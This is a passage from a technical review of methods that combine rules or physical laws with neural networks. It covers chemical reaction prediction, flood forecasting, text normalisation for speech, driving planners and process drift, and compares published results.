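Another way is to build the rules into the network permanently. *KINS* (Magnini, Ciatto and Omicini, 2022) kept an ordinary network and added a small module for each rule. The module computes from the input how true the rule's condition is, and passes the result to the rest of the network. For flushes, it would output 1 if all five cards have the same suit. The network would then only have to learn how much weight to give the module's output, and would not have to learn that suits matter.

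This can work with few examples because the weight on a module's output does not change when the module outputs 0. The thousands of ordinary hands would therefore not affect that weight, and the 54 flushes could determine it. But if the training data had no flushes, the weight would keep its random starting value. KBANN has an advantage in that case because its initial weights already encode the rule.

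KINS has not been tested on a very rare class, because its published experiments used the DNA data and a breast cancer dataset, and neither has one. With 1,000 DNA sequences for training, the rules raised overall accuracy from 94.5% to 94.7%. Accuracy on intron–exon boundaries rose from 91.7% to 92.8%, while accuracy on exon–intron boundaries fell from 92.7% to 92.5%. The biologists' rules had found 38% of the intron–exon boundaries and only 4% of the exon–intron boundaries, so accuracy rose on the type the rules covered better. In the breast cancer experiment, accuracy rose from 96.0% to 96.7%, but those rules came from a decision tree, not from doctors.

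Evidence from process prediction is less encouraging, since the similar feature expansion of De Santis and colleagues had little effect.

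## Experiments with physical laws: chemical reactions and extreme floods

Laws of nature, unlike expert rules, have no exceptions, but how safe they are to impose on a network depends on how well people can express them in terms of the data. Chemists can state almost exactly how many bonds each atom may form. Mass is conserved in a river basin, but nobody measures all the water that enters and leaves it, and the equations for the water's path to the river are approximations.

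### Chemical bonds as tokens

In *Neural Petri Flows for Chemical Reactions* (2026), Escrig Molina and Probst trained a network to predict the products of chemical reactions and built the limits on bonds into a Petri net. Each atom has a place for its unused valence (its remaining capacity to form bonds), and each pair of atoms has a place for the bond between them. A single bond is one token, a double bond is two, and a bond in an aromatic ring such as benzene is one and a half.

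Forming a single bond takes one token from each atom's place and puts one into the place for their bond. Breaking the bond returns one token to each atom. An atom's unused tokens and the tokens in its bonds therefore always add up to the same total, its valence budget.

For example, one reaction joins two aromatic rings. A carbon in one ring is attached to bromine, and a carbon in the other is attached to boron. Each carbon has four tokens, with three used for bonds in its ring and one for the attached atom, so the bonds to bromine and boron must break before the two carbons can bond to each other. These three changes have six possible orders, and the net excludes the four in which the new bond forms too early. The other two orders lead to the same product.

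The network chooses one bond change at a time until it chooses to stop. At each step, the software masks every change that the atoms don't have enough tokens for, with an allowance of half a token for aromatic rings. The result therefore stays within this limit even if the network is untrained.

In earlier experiments, hard constraints hurt when they rejected correct outputs or led the model into dead ends. This mask avoids both problems. Escrig Molina and Probst proved that, as long as each bond changes at most once, the mask can block some orders of bond changes but never a product that respects the budgets, because breaking the old bonds first is always allowed. The network can also stop after any step, so an early choice cannot force it into an improbable ending.

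### A guarantee without a gain in accuracy

The table shows results on 4,667 test reactions from a collection of patents, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Accuracy, 1,995 training reactions | Accuracy, 37,220 training reactions | Predictions within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change at a time, with mask | 84.3% | 93.3% | 100% |
| One change at a time, no mask | 84.2% | 93.1% | 99.98% |
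| All changes at once, no mask | 66.3% | 79.7% | 97.21% |
| All changes at once, then repaired | – | 81.6% | 100% |

The mask did not measurably change accuracy, even with few training examples. The network that predicted all changes at once violated a budget in 2.79% of cases. Choosing one change at a time reduced this to 0.02% without any mask, so removing the remaining violations could correct at most about one prediction in 5,000. This fits Wang and colleagues' theorem that a rule cannot help much if the network's predictions already satisfy it. Repairing every violation of the all-at-once network raised its accuracy by only 1.9 points, because most of its wrong predictions were still valid.

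The guarantee matters more when the reactions come from a different collection. On 5,000 reactions from USPTO-480K, the network without the mask violated a budget in 0.16% of cases, eight times as often as before. The masked network violated none and was equally accurate.

Even this rule is not quite exact when implemented in software. In a larger experiment on USPTO-480K, all the masked predictions stayed within the permitted budgets, but a standard chemistry program rejected 41 of about 40,000 as impossible molecules because of the half-token allowance for aromatic rings. The tokens also do not record whether unused valence is a hydrogen atom or an electric charge, so further rules must turn them back into molecules. For 3.4% of the test reactions, the bond changes computed from the known answer did not reproduce the recorded product.

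A rule that is slightly too narrow can exclude a rare case. In another experiment, the tokens were electrons and the network predicted the individual steps of reactions. One version moved electrons only in pairs, and another could also move single electrons. The two were equally accurate on the 98.2% of steps that involve only pairs. The first version could not predict any of the 2,905 single-electron steps, while the second predicted 91% of them. Because these steps are rare, overall accuracy differed by only 1.6 points, 88.9% against 90.5%.

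### Learning from five examples per class

Escrig Molina and Probst also tested whether the net helps a network sort reactions into 50 types. It made a large difference when examples were scarce. They used the net in two ways. A *difference readout* subtracts a description of the starting molecules from a description of the products, so that atoms far from the reaction cancel out. A *bond-change classifier* takes as input the smallest list of bond changes that turns one side of the reaction into the other. Separate software computes this list without training.

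The table compares each network with one of the same size that lacks the corresponding structure. The last column gives results for networks trained on smaller molecules and tested on larger ones.

| Classifier | Full training set | 1,000 reactions | 250 reactions | Larger molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference readout | 97.5% | 91.3% | 61.2% | 67.4% |
| Generic readout | 97.7% | 78.6% | 32.1% | 71.8% |
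| Bond-change classifier | 98.8% | 95.1% | 81.2% | 76.1% |
| Generic network, same bond changes | 98.6% | 93.8% | 49.0% | 82.8% |

With 250 reactions, or five per class, the net's structure raised accuracy by about 30 points in both comparisons. With 1,000 reactions, only the difference readout had a statistically significant advantage. With larger molecules, neither method helped, and the difference readout was significantly worse than its generic counterpart.

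The benefit seems to come largely from directing the network to what changed, which does not require a Petri net. An older method, DRFP, lists the molecular fragments that differ between the two sides of a reaction. It reached 65.0% with 250 reactions, more than the difference readout, though much less than the bond-change classifier.

All 50 types were equally common in these tests, so the results apply to small datasets, not to rare classes that compete with common ones. A test on enzyme reactions comes closer to the rare-class problem, because its classes had a median of four training examples. The difference readout, with an added filter for solvents and catalysts, identified the exact class in 67.9% of cases, compared with 59.3% for a DRFP similarity search. This test did not include a generic network for comparison, so it does not isolate the network's contribution.

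### A network that cannot lose water

Hydrologists predict a river's flow from recent weather and fixed features of its basin, such as soil and slope. The rarest cases are the largest floods. Hydrologists measure a flood's rarity by its return period. A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of being exceeded in any given year.

An ordinary LSTM can predict more water than has fallen as rain. *MC-LSTM* (Hoedt et al., 2021) describes a version that cannot make this error. Its memory consists of stores of water, measured in millimetres. Each day, the network divides the rain among the stores, moves water between them and releases some from each.

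Suppose two stores hold 40 and 20 mm of water, and 30 mm of rain is split equally between them, bringing them to 55 and 35 mm. If the network releases 40% of the first and 10% of the second, 25.5 mm flows out and 64.5 mm remains, which adds up to the original 90 mm. Another store collects water that evaporates or otherwise never reaches the river, and the software excludes its output from the prediction.

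Hoedt and colleagues found that this network was slightly less accurate than an ordinary LSTM overall but better on the highest 2% of flows. They did not check whether the test floods were larger than those in the training data.

### Floods larger than any in training

Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) published a stricter test a year later in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*. They trained models on 498 US basins using only years without a flood above the 5-year level, then tested them on years with larger floods. The test contained 1,620 such years, counting each basin separately, and 84 of them had a flood above the 100-year level.

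They compared both kinds of LSTM with two models that use no neural network. The Sacramento model represents a basin as a few connected water stores. The US National Water Model simulates physical processes in more detail.

The main measure was Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for a forecast no better than always predicting the average flow. High-flow bias is the percentage by which a model over- or underestimates the top 2% of flows. The table gives medians over all basins. For the columns headed "all years", the researchers trained the networks on 1981–1995 without excluding large floods and tested them on 1996–2014.

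| Model | NSE, all years | NSE, extreme years | High-flow bias, all years | High-flow bias, extreme years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.71 | 0.81 | −7% | −17% |
| Mass-conserving LSTM | 0.72 | 0.77 | −13% | −24% |
| Sacramento | 0.63 | 0.66 | −16% | −31% |
| National Water Model | 0.63 | 0.67 | −13% | −20% |

NSE tends to be higher in wet years because flows vary more, so the two NSE columns are not comparable with each other. Conserving mass barely changed NSE over all years but lowered it by 0.04 in extreme years. It also made the LSTM underestimate high flows more. However, the high-flow measure is unstable. In a test on the 1990s, the mass-conserving LSTM had the slightly smaller high-flow bias, which may explain why Hoedt and colleagues reached a different conclusion.

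The National Water Model predicted peaks slightly better than the LSTM for floods between the 25-year and 100-year levels. But it had an advantage, because the US weather agency had tuned it on data from 2009 to 2013 without excluding large floods.

Frame and colleagues conclude that hydrologists' distrust of neural networks in extreme conditions is mistaken. They also argue that a constraint can only reduce the range of functions a network can represent, so it helps only if it makes a good function easier to find. Constraints could still be considerably useful, because many functions can fit moderate floods equally well but give very different predictions for larger ones, and a good constraint would exclude some of those that predict larger floods badly.

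Conservation of mass rules out few of the network's possible predictions, because it fixes the total amount of water but not when the water reaches the river. After a storm, the network can release the water at once, store it for months or count it as evaporation, and only the immediate release produces a flood.

### When the rainfall data are wrong

Conserving mass can also make predictions worse, because the network conserves the measured rain, not the actual rain. Suppose 100 mm falls on a basin, but the gauges miss the centre of the storm and the dataset records 70 mm. If 80 mm then reaches the river, a mass-conserving network with no stored water cannot predict more than 70 mm. An ordinary LSTM can learn that recorded rain in this basin tends to be too low.

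The opposite error does less harm. If the dataset records too much rain, the mass-conserving LSTM can put the excess into the store for evaporation and other losses, but it has no equivalent source of extra water when the dataset records too little.

The hydrologist Keith Beven suggested that such measurement errors might explain why neural networks outperform traditional river models, which also conserve mass. *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2023) tested this with two rainfall datasets that disagree about long-term totals. One of them, Daymet, probably overstates rainfall in the eastern United States.

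With Daymet, median NSE was 0.77 for the LSTM, 0.76 for the mass-conserving LSTM and 0.65 for the Sacramento model. With the other dataset, NLDAS, it was 0.74, 0.74 and 0.67. Conserving mass therefore explains only a small part of the gap between the Sacramento model and the LSTM, and most of the gap must come from the Sacramento model's other assumptions.

This result may understate the problem for floods. Daymet mostly overestimates rain, an error the mass-conserving LSTM can compensate for, and the test covered ordinary flows as well as high ones. Estimates of a basin's average rainfall also tend to have larger errors during extreme storms.

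### Networks that adjust a river model

A hybrid model imposes more structure than conservation of mass alone. *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2025) uses an LSTM to set the parameters of HBV, a traditional model that passes water through stores for snow, soil and groundwater. These parameters include how quickly a store drains, and HBV's equations calculate the flow. The hybrid runs 16 copies of HBV with different parameters and averages their results.

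The researchers repeated the flood test on 531 basins, again training only on years without a flood above the 5-year level. Over the whole test period, median NSE was 0.75 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV alone. The LSTM also predicted peaks slightly better up to the 25-year level. Above that level, the difference between the LSTM and the hybrid was smaller than the variation between training runs of the same model. For the largest floods, all three models typically missed the peak by close to 60%.

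The LSTM and the hybrid failed for different reasons. An LSTM's prediction is a weighted sum of numbers between −1 and 1, so the prediction has a maximum once training has fixed the weights. Here, the maximum was about 84 mm of water per day, however much rain fell. In a cluster of rainy basins in the Pacific Northwest, the hybrid predicted floods above the 100-year level better than the LSTM did. Of the ten basins there with the largest errors, seven had floods above the LSTM's maximum. Excluding large floods from training had made this maximum lower than it would be in normal use.

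The hybrid has no such maximum, but HBV sends all water through its stores, with no direct path for rain that runs straight off the ground. The missing path matters in dry regions, where short, intense storms cause many floods. The LSTM did better than the hybrid in the dry centre of the country. The network adjusted one of HBV's settings to compensate, but that setting reached the end of its permitted range during intense storms.

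Four of the largest floods illustrate both problems. In two, the recorded rain could account for the flood, but the hybrid predicted far too little flow, probably because its stores released the water too slowly. In the other two, more water flowed down the river than the dataset recorded as rain. The dataset may have missed some rain, or melting snow may have added water that HBV's snow equations did not reproduce.

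Acuña Espinoza and colleagues found no strong evidence that either approach extrapolates better, and suggested adding a path for fast runoff. Song, Sawadekar and colleagues view hybrid models more favourably. In *Physics-Informed, Differentiable Hydrologic Models for Capturing Unseen Extreme Events* (2026), they suggest that conservation of mass and HBV's simple equations for water movement reduce the underestimation of peaks. Jonathan Frame, a co-author, led the studies that found conserving mass unhelpful. Those findings are compatible with the paper's suggestion, because a hybrid also constrains how water moves, while the mass-conserving LSTM has to learn that from data.

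In September 2026, *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation* (Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues, 2026) introduced a hybrid with a fast-runoff path and compared its hourly flow predictions with and without that path. Median NSE hardly changed, at 0.710 with the path and 0.706 without, but errors in flood peaks fell at every level of rarity, and fell most for sudden floods in small, dry basins. This supports the explanation that HBV's structure had been limiting the network. It is also another case in which an overall score hardly reflected an improvement on rare events.

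The new hybrid also predicted the largest floods better than an hourly LSTM. For floods above the 100-year level, the LSTM's median peak error was 59%, and the hybrid's was about a third lower. The hybrid's median NSE was slightly worse, at 0.710 compared with the LSTM's 0.726. However, the two models used different rainfall data, so better measurements may explain part of the hybrid's advantage. Yang and colleagues also split the data by date and did not remove large floods from training, so their comparison is a less strict test of extrapolation than the two earlier flood experiments.

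## Rules beside neural networks in speech and driving systems

A hybrid flood model runs its equations in ordinary weather as well as in storms. Some practical designs instead apply rules to only some inputs, much as Mustroph and Rinderle-Ma's guidance acts only at decision points. This protects the other inputs from faulty rules, but it requires a test that decides whether the rules apply to each input. One speech design tests for the type of input, and one driving design tests for how unfamiliar the input is.

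### Reading "3 cm" aloud

Text normalisation is the step in a speech system that turns written forms such as "3 cm" into spoken words. The right reading can depend on context. For example, "123" is "one hundred twenty three" in "123 pages" but "one twenty three" in "123 King Ave".

In *Neural Models of Text Normalization for Speech Applications*, Zhang, Sproat and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks at Google to convert written text into its spoken form. The networks were very accurate overall but occasionally made errors such as reading "3 cm" as "three kilometers". Zhang and colleagues call these errors unrecoverable, because a listener cannot work out the original meaning. Saying "forty five kilometer" instead of "forty five kilometers" is also wrong, but the listener still learns the distance.

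Google's deployed system, Kestrel, relied on hand-written grammars. Zhang and colleagues tested their networks offline, mainly on Wikipedia sentences. *A Chat About Boring Problems* (2023) reports that most production systems still used hand-written grammars for all or part of the task.

### Building a grammar that lists the readings

Kestrel's grammars have to find the one correct reading. A covering grammar is simpler to build because it only lists the reasonable readings, and the network selects one. Zhang and colleagues' software learns most of its covering grammar from examples.

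For numbers, people supply the basic number words and about 300 examples of longer numbers. In French, 97 is "quatre-vingt-dix-sept", literally "four twenty ten seven". The software lists ways to build 97 by adding and multiplying, such as 90 + 7 and 4 × 20 + 10 + 7. It also lists ways to combine the four words, such as 4 + 20 + 10 + 7 and 4 × 20 + 10 + 7. Only 4 × 20 + 10 + 7 is on both lists, so the software adds that pattern to the grammar.

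The software aligns the parts of a written date with the spoken words. From "Jan 4, 1999" and "January the fourth nineteen ninety nine", it learns the pattern *month, "the", ordinal number, year*. It can then produce "March the fifth twenty twelve" without having seen that date. It drops patterns that occur fewer than 50 times in the training data, because they may be accidental. Engineers still write some parts by hand, including the rules for reading English years.

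The grammar then checks each token, which is a word, a number or a longer expression such as a date. If the grammar has readings for the token, the network must choose among them; otherwise it chooses freely. The best version used the grammar only at prediction time. It removed forbidden readings without rescaling the probabilities of the others, to avoid the distortion that masking can cause.

In about 10 million English tokens, the grammar had readings for only 500,000. Its list included the reference reading for about 99% of these.

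### Small average gains, large gains on measurements

The table shows accuracy on an English test set of about a million tokens.

| Type of token | Network alone | With the grammar |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 99.17% | 99.22% |
| Ordinary words | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Dates | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| Money | 89.8% | 92.4% |
| Measurements | 73.3% | 88.5% |

The network did badly on measurements because Kestrel had changed how it split text into tokens. "5 kilograms" was two tokens in the training data but one in this test set. On a smaller test set with the old splitting, the grammar raised accuracy on measurements only from 97.2% to 97.9%. The grammar therefore helped most when the input format had changed to one the network had rarely seen.

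In the larger test, the network gave different answers with and without the grammar, at least one of them wrong, for several hundred tokens. On these tokens, it made 550 errors alone and 101 with the grammar. Many of the remaining errors were mild. For example, the network read "45 minutes" as "forty five millimeters" alone and as "forty five minute" with the grammar. But a mistake in the grammar also made the network read "4 kg" as "four grams".

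Results for Russian were less favourable. On the larger Russian test, the grammar lowered accuracy on decimals from 77.6% to 76.5% and on telephone numbers from 95.5% to 93.4%. The new errors on decimals were wrong grammatical endings, not wrong numbers.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on 540,000 English tokens that human annotators had corrected. The grammar changed only 80 outputs, and each change corrected an unrecoverable error, such as reading a sum in euros as dollars. This prevented about one serious error per 6,750 tokens and raised overall accuracy by 0.02 percentage points.

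Zhang and colleagues put the combined system's error rate at 0.28% after discounting acceptable answers and annotation errors, and estimated Kestrel's at 0.67%. However, the combined system made some errors that Kestrel never makes, such as reading "but" as "Sunday", so its lower error rate does not make it the safer choice for reading out directions or prices.

### Are the grammars still necessary?

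*Shallow Fusion of Weighted Finite-State Transducer and Language Model for Text Normalization* (2022) uses a grammar to produce all the candidate readings and a pretrained language model to pick the one that best fits the sentence. This requires no training pairs of written and spoken text, but the language model cannot choose a reading that the grammar did not produce.

Larger language models have since weakened the case for grammars. *A Chat About Boring Problems* argued in 2023 that these models make very few unrecoverable errors. Richard Sproat, a co-author of the 2019 study, was not convinced that they had solved the problem. In *Last Words*, Li and Sproat (2026) point out that only the newest GPT model had matched Kestrel and that some unrecoverable errors remained.

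Li and Sproat then ran a stricter test. They invented six number systems that no model could have seen before and gave each model a few dozen examples per system. The models then had to read 500 new numbers below a million. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, did poorly. Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, made no errors on four of the systems.

Its apparent errors on the other two came from a bug in the researchers' own grammar. They had meant to put the multiplier "one" before the word for thousand and all other multipliers after it, but the grammar also put every multiplier that starts with the digit 1, such as 163, before the word. They had also left out a few examples that might have revealed this pattern. Li and Sproat conclude that the model performed the task perfectly and the problem of reading numbers is practically solved. Their test did not require using context to choose between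 readings, as "123 King Ave" does.

A speech system also has to respond quickly, which favours small models. Li, Liang and colleagues (*StreamTN*, 2026) fine-tuned a Chinese language model with 0.6 billion parameters to replace the rules, and reported better results than a rule-based toolkit on 1,262 test samples. But their score counts correct characters, so a wrong digit that changes a price can lower it no more than a harmless error does.

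Grammars remain attractive for languages with few existing tools. *Tha* (Yath, 2026) presents one for Khmer, which is written without spaces between words. Even number words are hard to identify in Khmer, because the word for "two" is also the beginning of the word for "melodious". The software therefore rejects any match that starts or ends inside a syllable. In a test on 2,906 sentences, it converted number words and other spoken forms back to written ones, changing 158 sentences, 153 of them correctly.

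### RuleFuser: more weight for rules on unfamiliar roads

In driving, the type of situation is harder to define in advance. Patrikar, Veer and colleagues (2024), in *RuleFuser*, used unfamiliarity as the trigger instead. Their system combines a neural network that imitates human drivers with a planner that follows traffic rules. It plans three seconds of driving in four steps:

1. The software generates a set of candidate paths for the car.
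2. The rule-based planner scores each path on seven ranked rules, with avoiding collisions first. It converts the scores into probabilities p and multiplies them by a constant N_prior. The results act like counts of imaginary past examples.
3. The network estimates how much evidence n the training data provide for each path in this situation. Evidence is high if the situation and path resemble many training examples.
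4. The software adds the two numbers for each path, N_prior × p + n, and divides by the total over all paths. It chooses the path with the highest result.

Suppose N_prior is 100 and the rules favour slowing down, while the network favours keeping the same speed. The table compares a familiar scene (total evidence 900) with an unfamiliar one (total evidence 50). The network weights the actions in the same proportions in both.

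| Path | Count from rules | Evidence, familiar | Result, familiar | Evidence, unfamiliar | Result, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 70 | 90 | 16% | 5 | 50% |
| Keep speed | 20 | 765 | 79% | 42.5 | 42% |
| Change lane | 10 | 45 | 6% | 2.5 | 8% |

The car keeps its speed in the familiar scene and slows down in the unfamiliar one. The decision changes when total evidence falls below about 67. The rules always have some influence, but it shrinks as evidence grows.

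### Results on familiar and unfamiliar cities

Patrikar and colleagues trained the network on recorded drives from either Boston or Singapore and tested it on both cities. Each table cell gives results for the network alone, the rules alone and RuleFuser, in that order. The distance is the average gap between the planned path and the human driver's.

| Test | Distance (m) | Plans with a collision | Plans that leave the road |
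|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, familiar | 0.41 / 1.04 / 0.70 | 0.76% / 1.12% / 0.74% | 0.10% / 0.03% / 0.05% |
| Singapore, familiar | 0.44 / 1.08 / 0.80 | 0.39% / 0.36% / 0.29% | 0.14% / 0.01% / 0.01% |
| Singapore, unfamiliar | 0.76 / 1.08 / 0.96 | 0.59% / 0.36% / 0.34% | 0.45% / 0.01% / 0.01% |
| Boston, unfamiliar | 0.57 / 1.04 / 0.85 | 1.05% / 1.12% / 0.90% | 0.15% / 0.03% / 0.03% |

RuleFuser reduced collisions more in unfamiliar cities than in familiar ones, as intended. But when the unfamiliar city was Singapore, the rules alone did almost as well. The results with Boston as the unfamiliar city are better evidence for combining the network and the rules, because RuleFuser had fewer collisions there than either one alone.

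The trigger also affected plans in familiar scenes. RuleFuser's plans were 0.29 to 0.36 metres further from the human path than the network's own plans in familiar cities, and 0.20 to 0.28 metres further in unfamiliar ones. A different path is not necessarily worse, but imitation of human drivers declined most in the familiar cities, where the network had been best at it. Patrikar and colleagues had chosen the N_prior that gave the safest plans on validation data from the familiar city. A smaller value would have kept the plans closer to the human paths.

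RuleFuser also compares its method with a version that gives the rules a fixed weight in every scene. The full method achieved a better trade-off between safety and imitation, so the evidence estimate helped.

The rules caused some of the collisions. The rule-based planner assumes that other vehicles keep a constant speed, so it sometimes did not move forward fast enough to avoid a car approaching from behind. The test may exaggerate this problem, because the other vehicles follow their recorded paths and cannot brake in response to the new plan. Patrikar and colleagues left tests in an interactive simulation to future work.

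### Later planners choose by score

Several later systems compare the proposed paths directly instead of estimating how unfamiliar the scene is. *SAH-Drive* (Fan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses rules for regular driving and a neural network for rare situations, the reverse of RuleFuser's arrangement. The software scores both planners' proposals for safety, progress and comfort. If only one planner scores poorly, the other drives. If both score poorly, the network drives, since it is more likely to find a way out. If neither does, the choice depends on how well each has done recently. The network drove 6.7% of the time in one ordinary scene and 43.3% of the time in one scene with an illegally parked car.

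In *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026), a rule-based planner and a largely learned one each propose a path at every step. A shared check rejects any path that it predicts will cause a collision within two seconds. The software then chooses the path with the higher score, or brakes hard if neither passes.

The table shows simulation scores out of 100. The other vehicles react to the car in these tests.

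| Planner | Regular scenes (Val14) | Rare scenes (interPlan) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone (PDM-Closed) | 92 | 41–42 |
| SAH-Drive | 90 | 64 |
| Mosaic | 94 | 54 |

SAH-Drive gained 22 points on rare scenes and lost two on regular ones, so it raises the average score only if more than about 8% of scenes are rare. On another pair of test sets, it gained eight points on hard scenes and lost four on random ones, so more than a third of scenes would have to be hard for the average to rise. Most of the gain on rare scenes came from the network, which scored 62 on them without the rule-based planner.

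Mosaic outperformed both of its planners in regular and rare scenes. In 1,118 regular scenes, each original planner caused 25 collisions. The safety check reduced this to 16. Without the check, there were 40. Choosing between planners did not prevent further collisions, but it raised the driving score. But Mosaic scored up to 2.4 points lower than the better of its two planners in four of 14 types of regular scene. Le Large and colleagues explain that one planner is consistently better in these scenes, so any switch to the other lowers the score. The rare-scene results are less certain, because interPlan has only 80 scenes.

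*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) describes a planner that generates 15 rule-based paths and uses its network only if every path would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress. A system with a covering grammar has the same fallback, since its network chooses freely when the grammar has no reading.

The evidence for all these driving systems comes from recorded data or simulation, not from cars on the road.

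### When the trigger fails

A trigger based on type fails where the grammar has gaps. The network could read "but" as "Sunday" because the grammar had no readings for that word. Rare formats are especially likely to be missing from the grammar because the software drops patterns with fewer than 50 examples. The network has also had the least chance to learn these formats, so the grammar can fail to protect against errors in the cases that most need it.

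A grammar that covers only part of an expression can do more harm than one that returns no answer. *EmergentTTS-Eval* (2025) reports that a rule-based tool split "$1,890.125375" into 1,890.1 dollars and a separate number, 25,375. A language model used for the same step avoided many but not all such errors.

Engineers can find many of these gaps by listing the inputs for which the grammar produces no output. They can then extend the grammar or, as Zhang and colleagues also do, fix the reading of a particular input by hand.

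A wrong estimate of unfamiliarity is harder to notice. If the network assigns high evidence to a scene unlike any in its training data, RuleFuser gives the rules little influence when the network is least reliable. Total evidence fell by two thirds when a network trained on Boston was used in Singapore, but by only a fifth when one trained on Singapore was used in Boston. In the numerical example, a fall of a fifth would lower the probability of the car keeping its speed only from 79% to 77%.

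This small fall does not prove the estimate was wrong. Patrikar and colleagues point out that many scenes, such as following a lane, are similar in both cities. The averages do not show whether evidence fell in the scenes where the network planned badly. Comparing evidence with the network's errors scene by scene would test this.

Even an accurate estimate of how unfamiliar a case is can be a poor basis for deciding when to give rules more weight. If a surgery room is closed, the patient's record does not show it, so the case would look familiar and the system would still rely on the network. A rule that applies to every operation planned for that room would catch the problem. Familiar steps in a new order may look unfamiliar even though the network can predict them well, and giving the rules more weight there could replace a correct prediction with a wrong one.

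## Processes that change, and remedies that need no rules

A case can also look familiar even though the process has changed since training. *When to Retrain* (2026) distinguishes three patterns of such change, known as drift. In abrupt drift the process changes at a single moment, in gradual drift old and new behaviour mix for a while, and in recurring drift the two alternate, for example with the seasons.

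A common argument for written rules is that processes change over time (drift). Donadello and colleagues and Mezini and colleagues both make this argument, but neither group tested its rules on a process that had changed.

### Updating the predictor

The simplest remedy is to learn from newer cases. Rizzi, Di Francescomarino and colleagues (2021), in *How do I update my model?*, predicted yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a bank would accept a loan application. They used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and compared four strategies:

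- keep the original model
- retrain on all cases with the original settings
- retrain on all cases and search for new settings
- update the original model incrementally with the new cases

Two of the five logs contain a known change. BPIC 2018 has 28,999 cases about EU payments to German farmers, and DriftRIO is a synthetic log of 2,000 loan applications. The researchers tested on the latest 20% of each log. The table shows AUROC for one outcome per log; 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

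| Log | Original model, first 10% of cases | Original model, first 40% | Full retraining, first 80% | Incremental update, from 10% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPIC 2018 (known change) | 0.532 | 0.543 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| DriftRIO (known change) | 0.603 | 0.559 | 0.965 | 0.964 |
| BPIC 2011 | 0.673 | 0.781 | 0.919 | 0.833 |
| BPIC 2012 | 0.576 | 0.631 | 0.702 | 0.671 |
| BPIC 2015 | 0.928 | 0.895 | 0.923 | 0.972 |

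On the two logs with a known change, four times as much old data hardly helped, but newer cases made the predictions almost perfect. On BPIC 2011, more old data closed nearly half of the gap, so part of the benefit of updating came from having more cases rather than newer ones.

Incremental updating was also much faster than full retraining. On BPIC 2018, updating an existing model took about seven minutes, while full retraining took about 75 hours. Retraining with the original settings also risked making predictions worse. For DriftRIO's other outcome, it lowered AUROC from 0.805 to 0.698, whereas retraining after a search for new settings raised it to 0.854.

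The study did not test neural networks or rules, and its updated models had plenty of new cases to learn from. The change in BPIC 2018 affects the last 30% of the training cases, about 7,000. Rules should matter most in the first days after a change, but the study did not examine those days separately.

### The missing test

No one appears to have published a test of written rules on a process log with a documented change. Such a test would need a log with a known change date and a description of the new procedure written before that date. BPIC 2018 is a candidate if such descriptions survive. Rizzi and colleagues knew of no other public BPIC log with an explicit change.

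Researchers could then compare the old network with an incrementally updated one week by week, each with and without the new rules. They would need separate results for cases that began before the change, because some of those may finish under the old procedure. They should also leave the rules in place until the next change, to measure the harm from outdated rules.

The advantage of rules probably depends on how long cases take. A repair workshop may complete hundreds of jobs under a new procedure within weeks, but a bank whose loan applications take months would wait much longer for completed examples.

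### When the procedure changes before the data

Suppose the workshop decides that from Monday, technicians must photograph every machine before servicing it. No past job includes this step, so neither retraining nor counting can predict it on Monday. A written rule can, but only if the software can insert the new activity rather than just rerank the network's candidates, which don't include Photograph.

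Lamaakal (2026), in *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*, tested a related situation in which the rule that defines the correct answer changes. For example, a bank that treats payments above 5,000 as suspicious may lower the threshold to 3,000. Stored payments between the two amounts then have the wrong label. Lamaakal's software compares the two versions of the rule, finds the records that the change could affect, relabels them and updates the predictor.

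The experiments applied artificial rule changes to financial, census, network-security and citation data. The old predictor was 82.7% accurate after a change. Retraining when a statistical detector flagged the change gave 87.6%, and Lamaakal's method gave 92.3%. Relabelling everything and retraining from scratch reached 92.8%, but took 993 seconds instead of 179.

Knowing exactly what has changed can therefore add several points of accuracy. But the revised rule in these experiments is correct by definition, and it can be used to relabel any old record. A new workshop procedure cannot be used to relabel old jobs in this way, because it specifies that a photograph should come before the service, but not whether staff will comply or what else they will do differently.

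### When the rule is out of date

The opposite problem arises if staff stop testing small appliances but the process diagram still requires a Test. A network updated on recent jobs learns to predict the skipped Test, but the diagram still favors performing it. Suppose skipping the Test has a compliance score of 0.83, performing it has a score of 1, and the rule weight is 0.9. Under the combined-score formula, the diagram can overturn network odds of up to 5.2 to 1 in favor of skipping. The software would therefore keep predicting a Test until about 84% of small appliances skipped it. If 80% skipped it, the software would be wrong for 80% of small appliances, compared with 20% for the network alone.

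Wang and colleagues' theorem suggests a way to notice when a process has stopped following a rule. A rule penalty helps only if the network breaks the rule more often than real cases do, so an operator can compare the two rates on recent cases and remove the penalty when the network's rate is no longer higher. The comparison cannot show whether the procedure has changed or staff are ignoring the old one, but forecasting doesn't require knowing which.

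Software can also revise the process model itself, which is the aim of *Online Discovery of Simulation Models for Evolving Business Processes (Extended Version)* (2025). However, software can learn the revised model only after new events occur, just as it can update a network only then. The revised model therefore lacks the main advantage of a written rule, which is that people can supply the rule in advance.

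### When only the frequencies change

Sometimes the permitted steps stay the same and only their frequencies change. A diagram of the process is then no help, because it was correct before the change and still is. A simple calculation can correct the network instead. It multiplies the probability of each option by

new share / share in the training data

and rescales the results to sum to one.

Suppose 90% of past jobs took the common branch and 10% the rare one, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 for a particular job. If the two branches have since become equally frequent, we multiply each probability by the branch's new frequency and divide by its old one. This gives 0.95 × 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.528 and 0.05 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 0.25, which rescale to about 0.68 and 0.32. The common branch is still more likely because the network gave it a higher probability for this job than its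 old frequency of 90%, so the job's own features favoured it.

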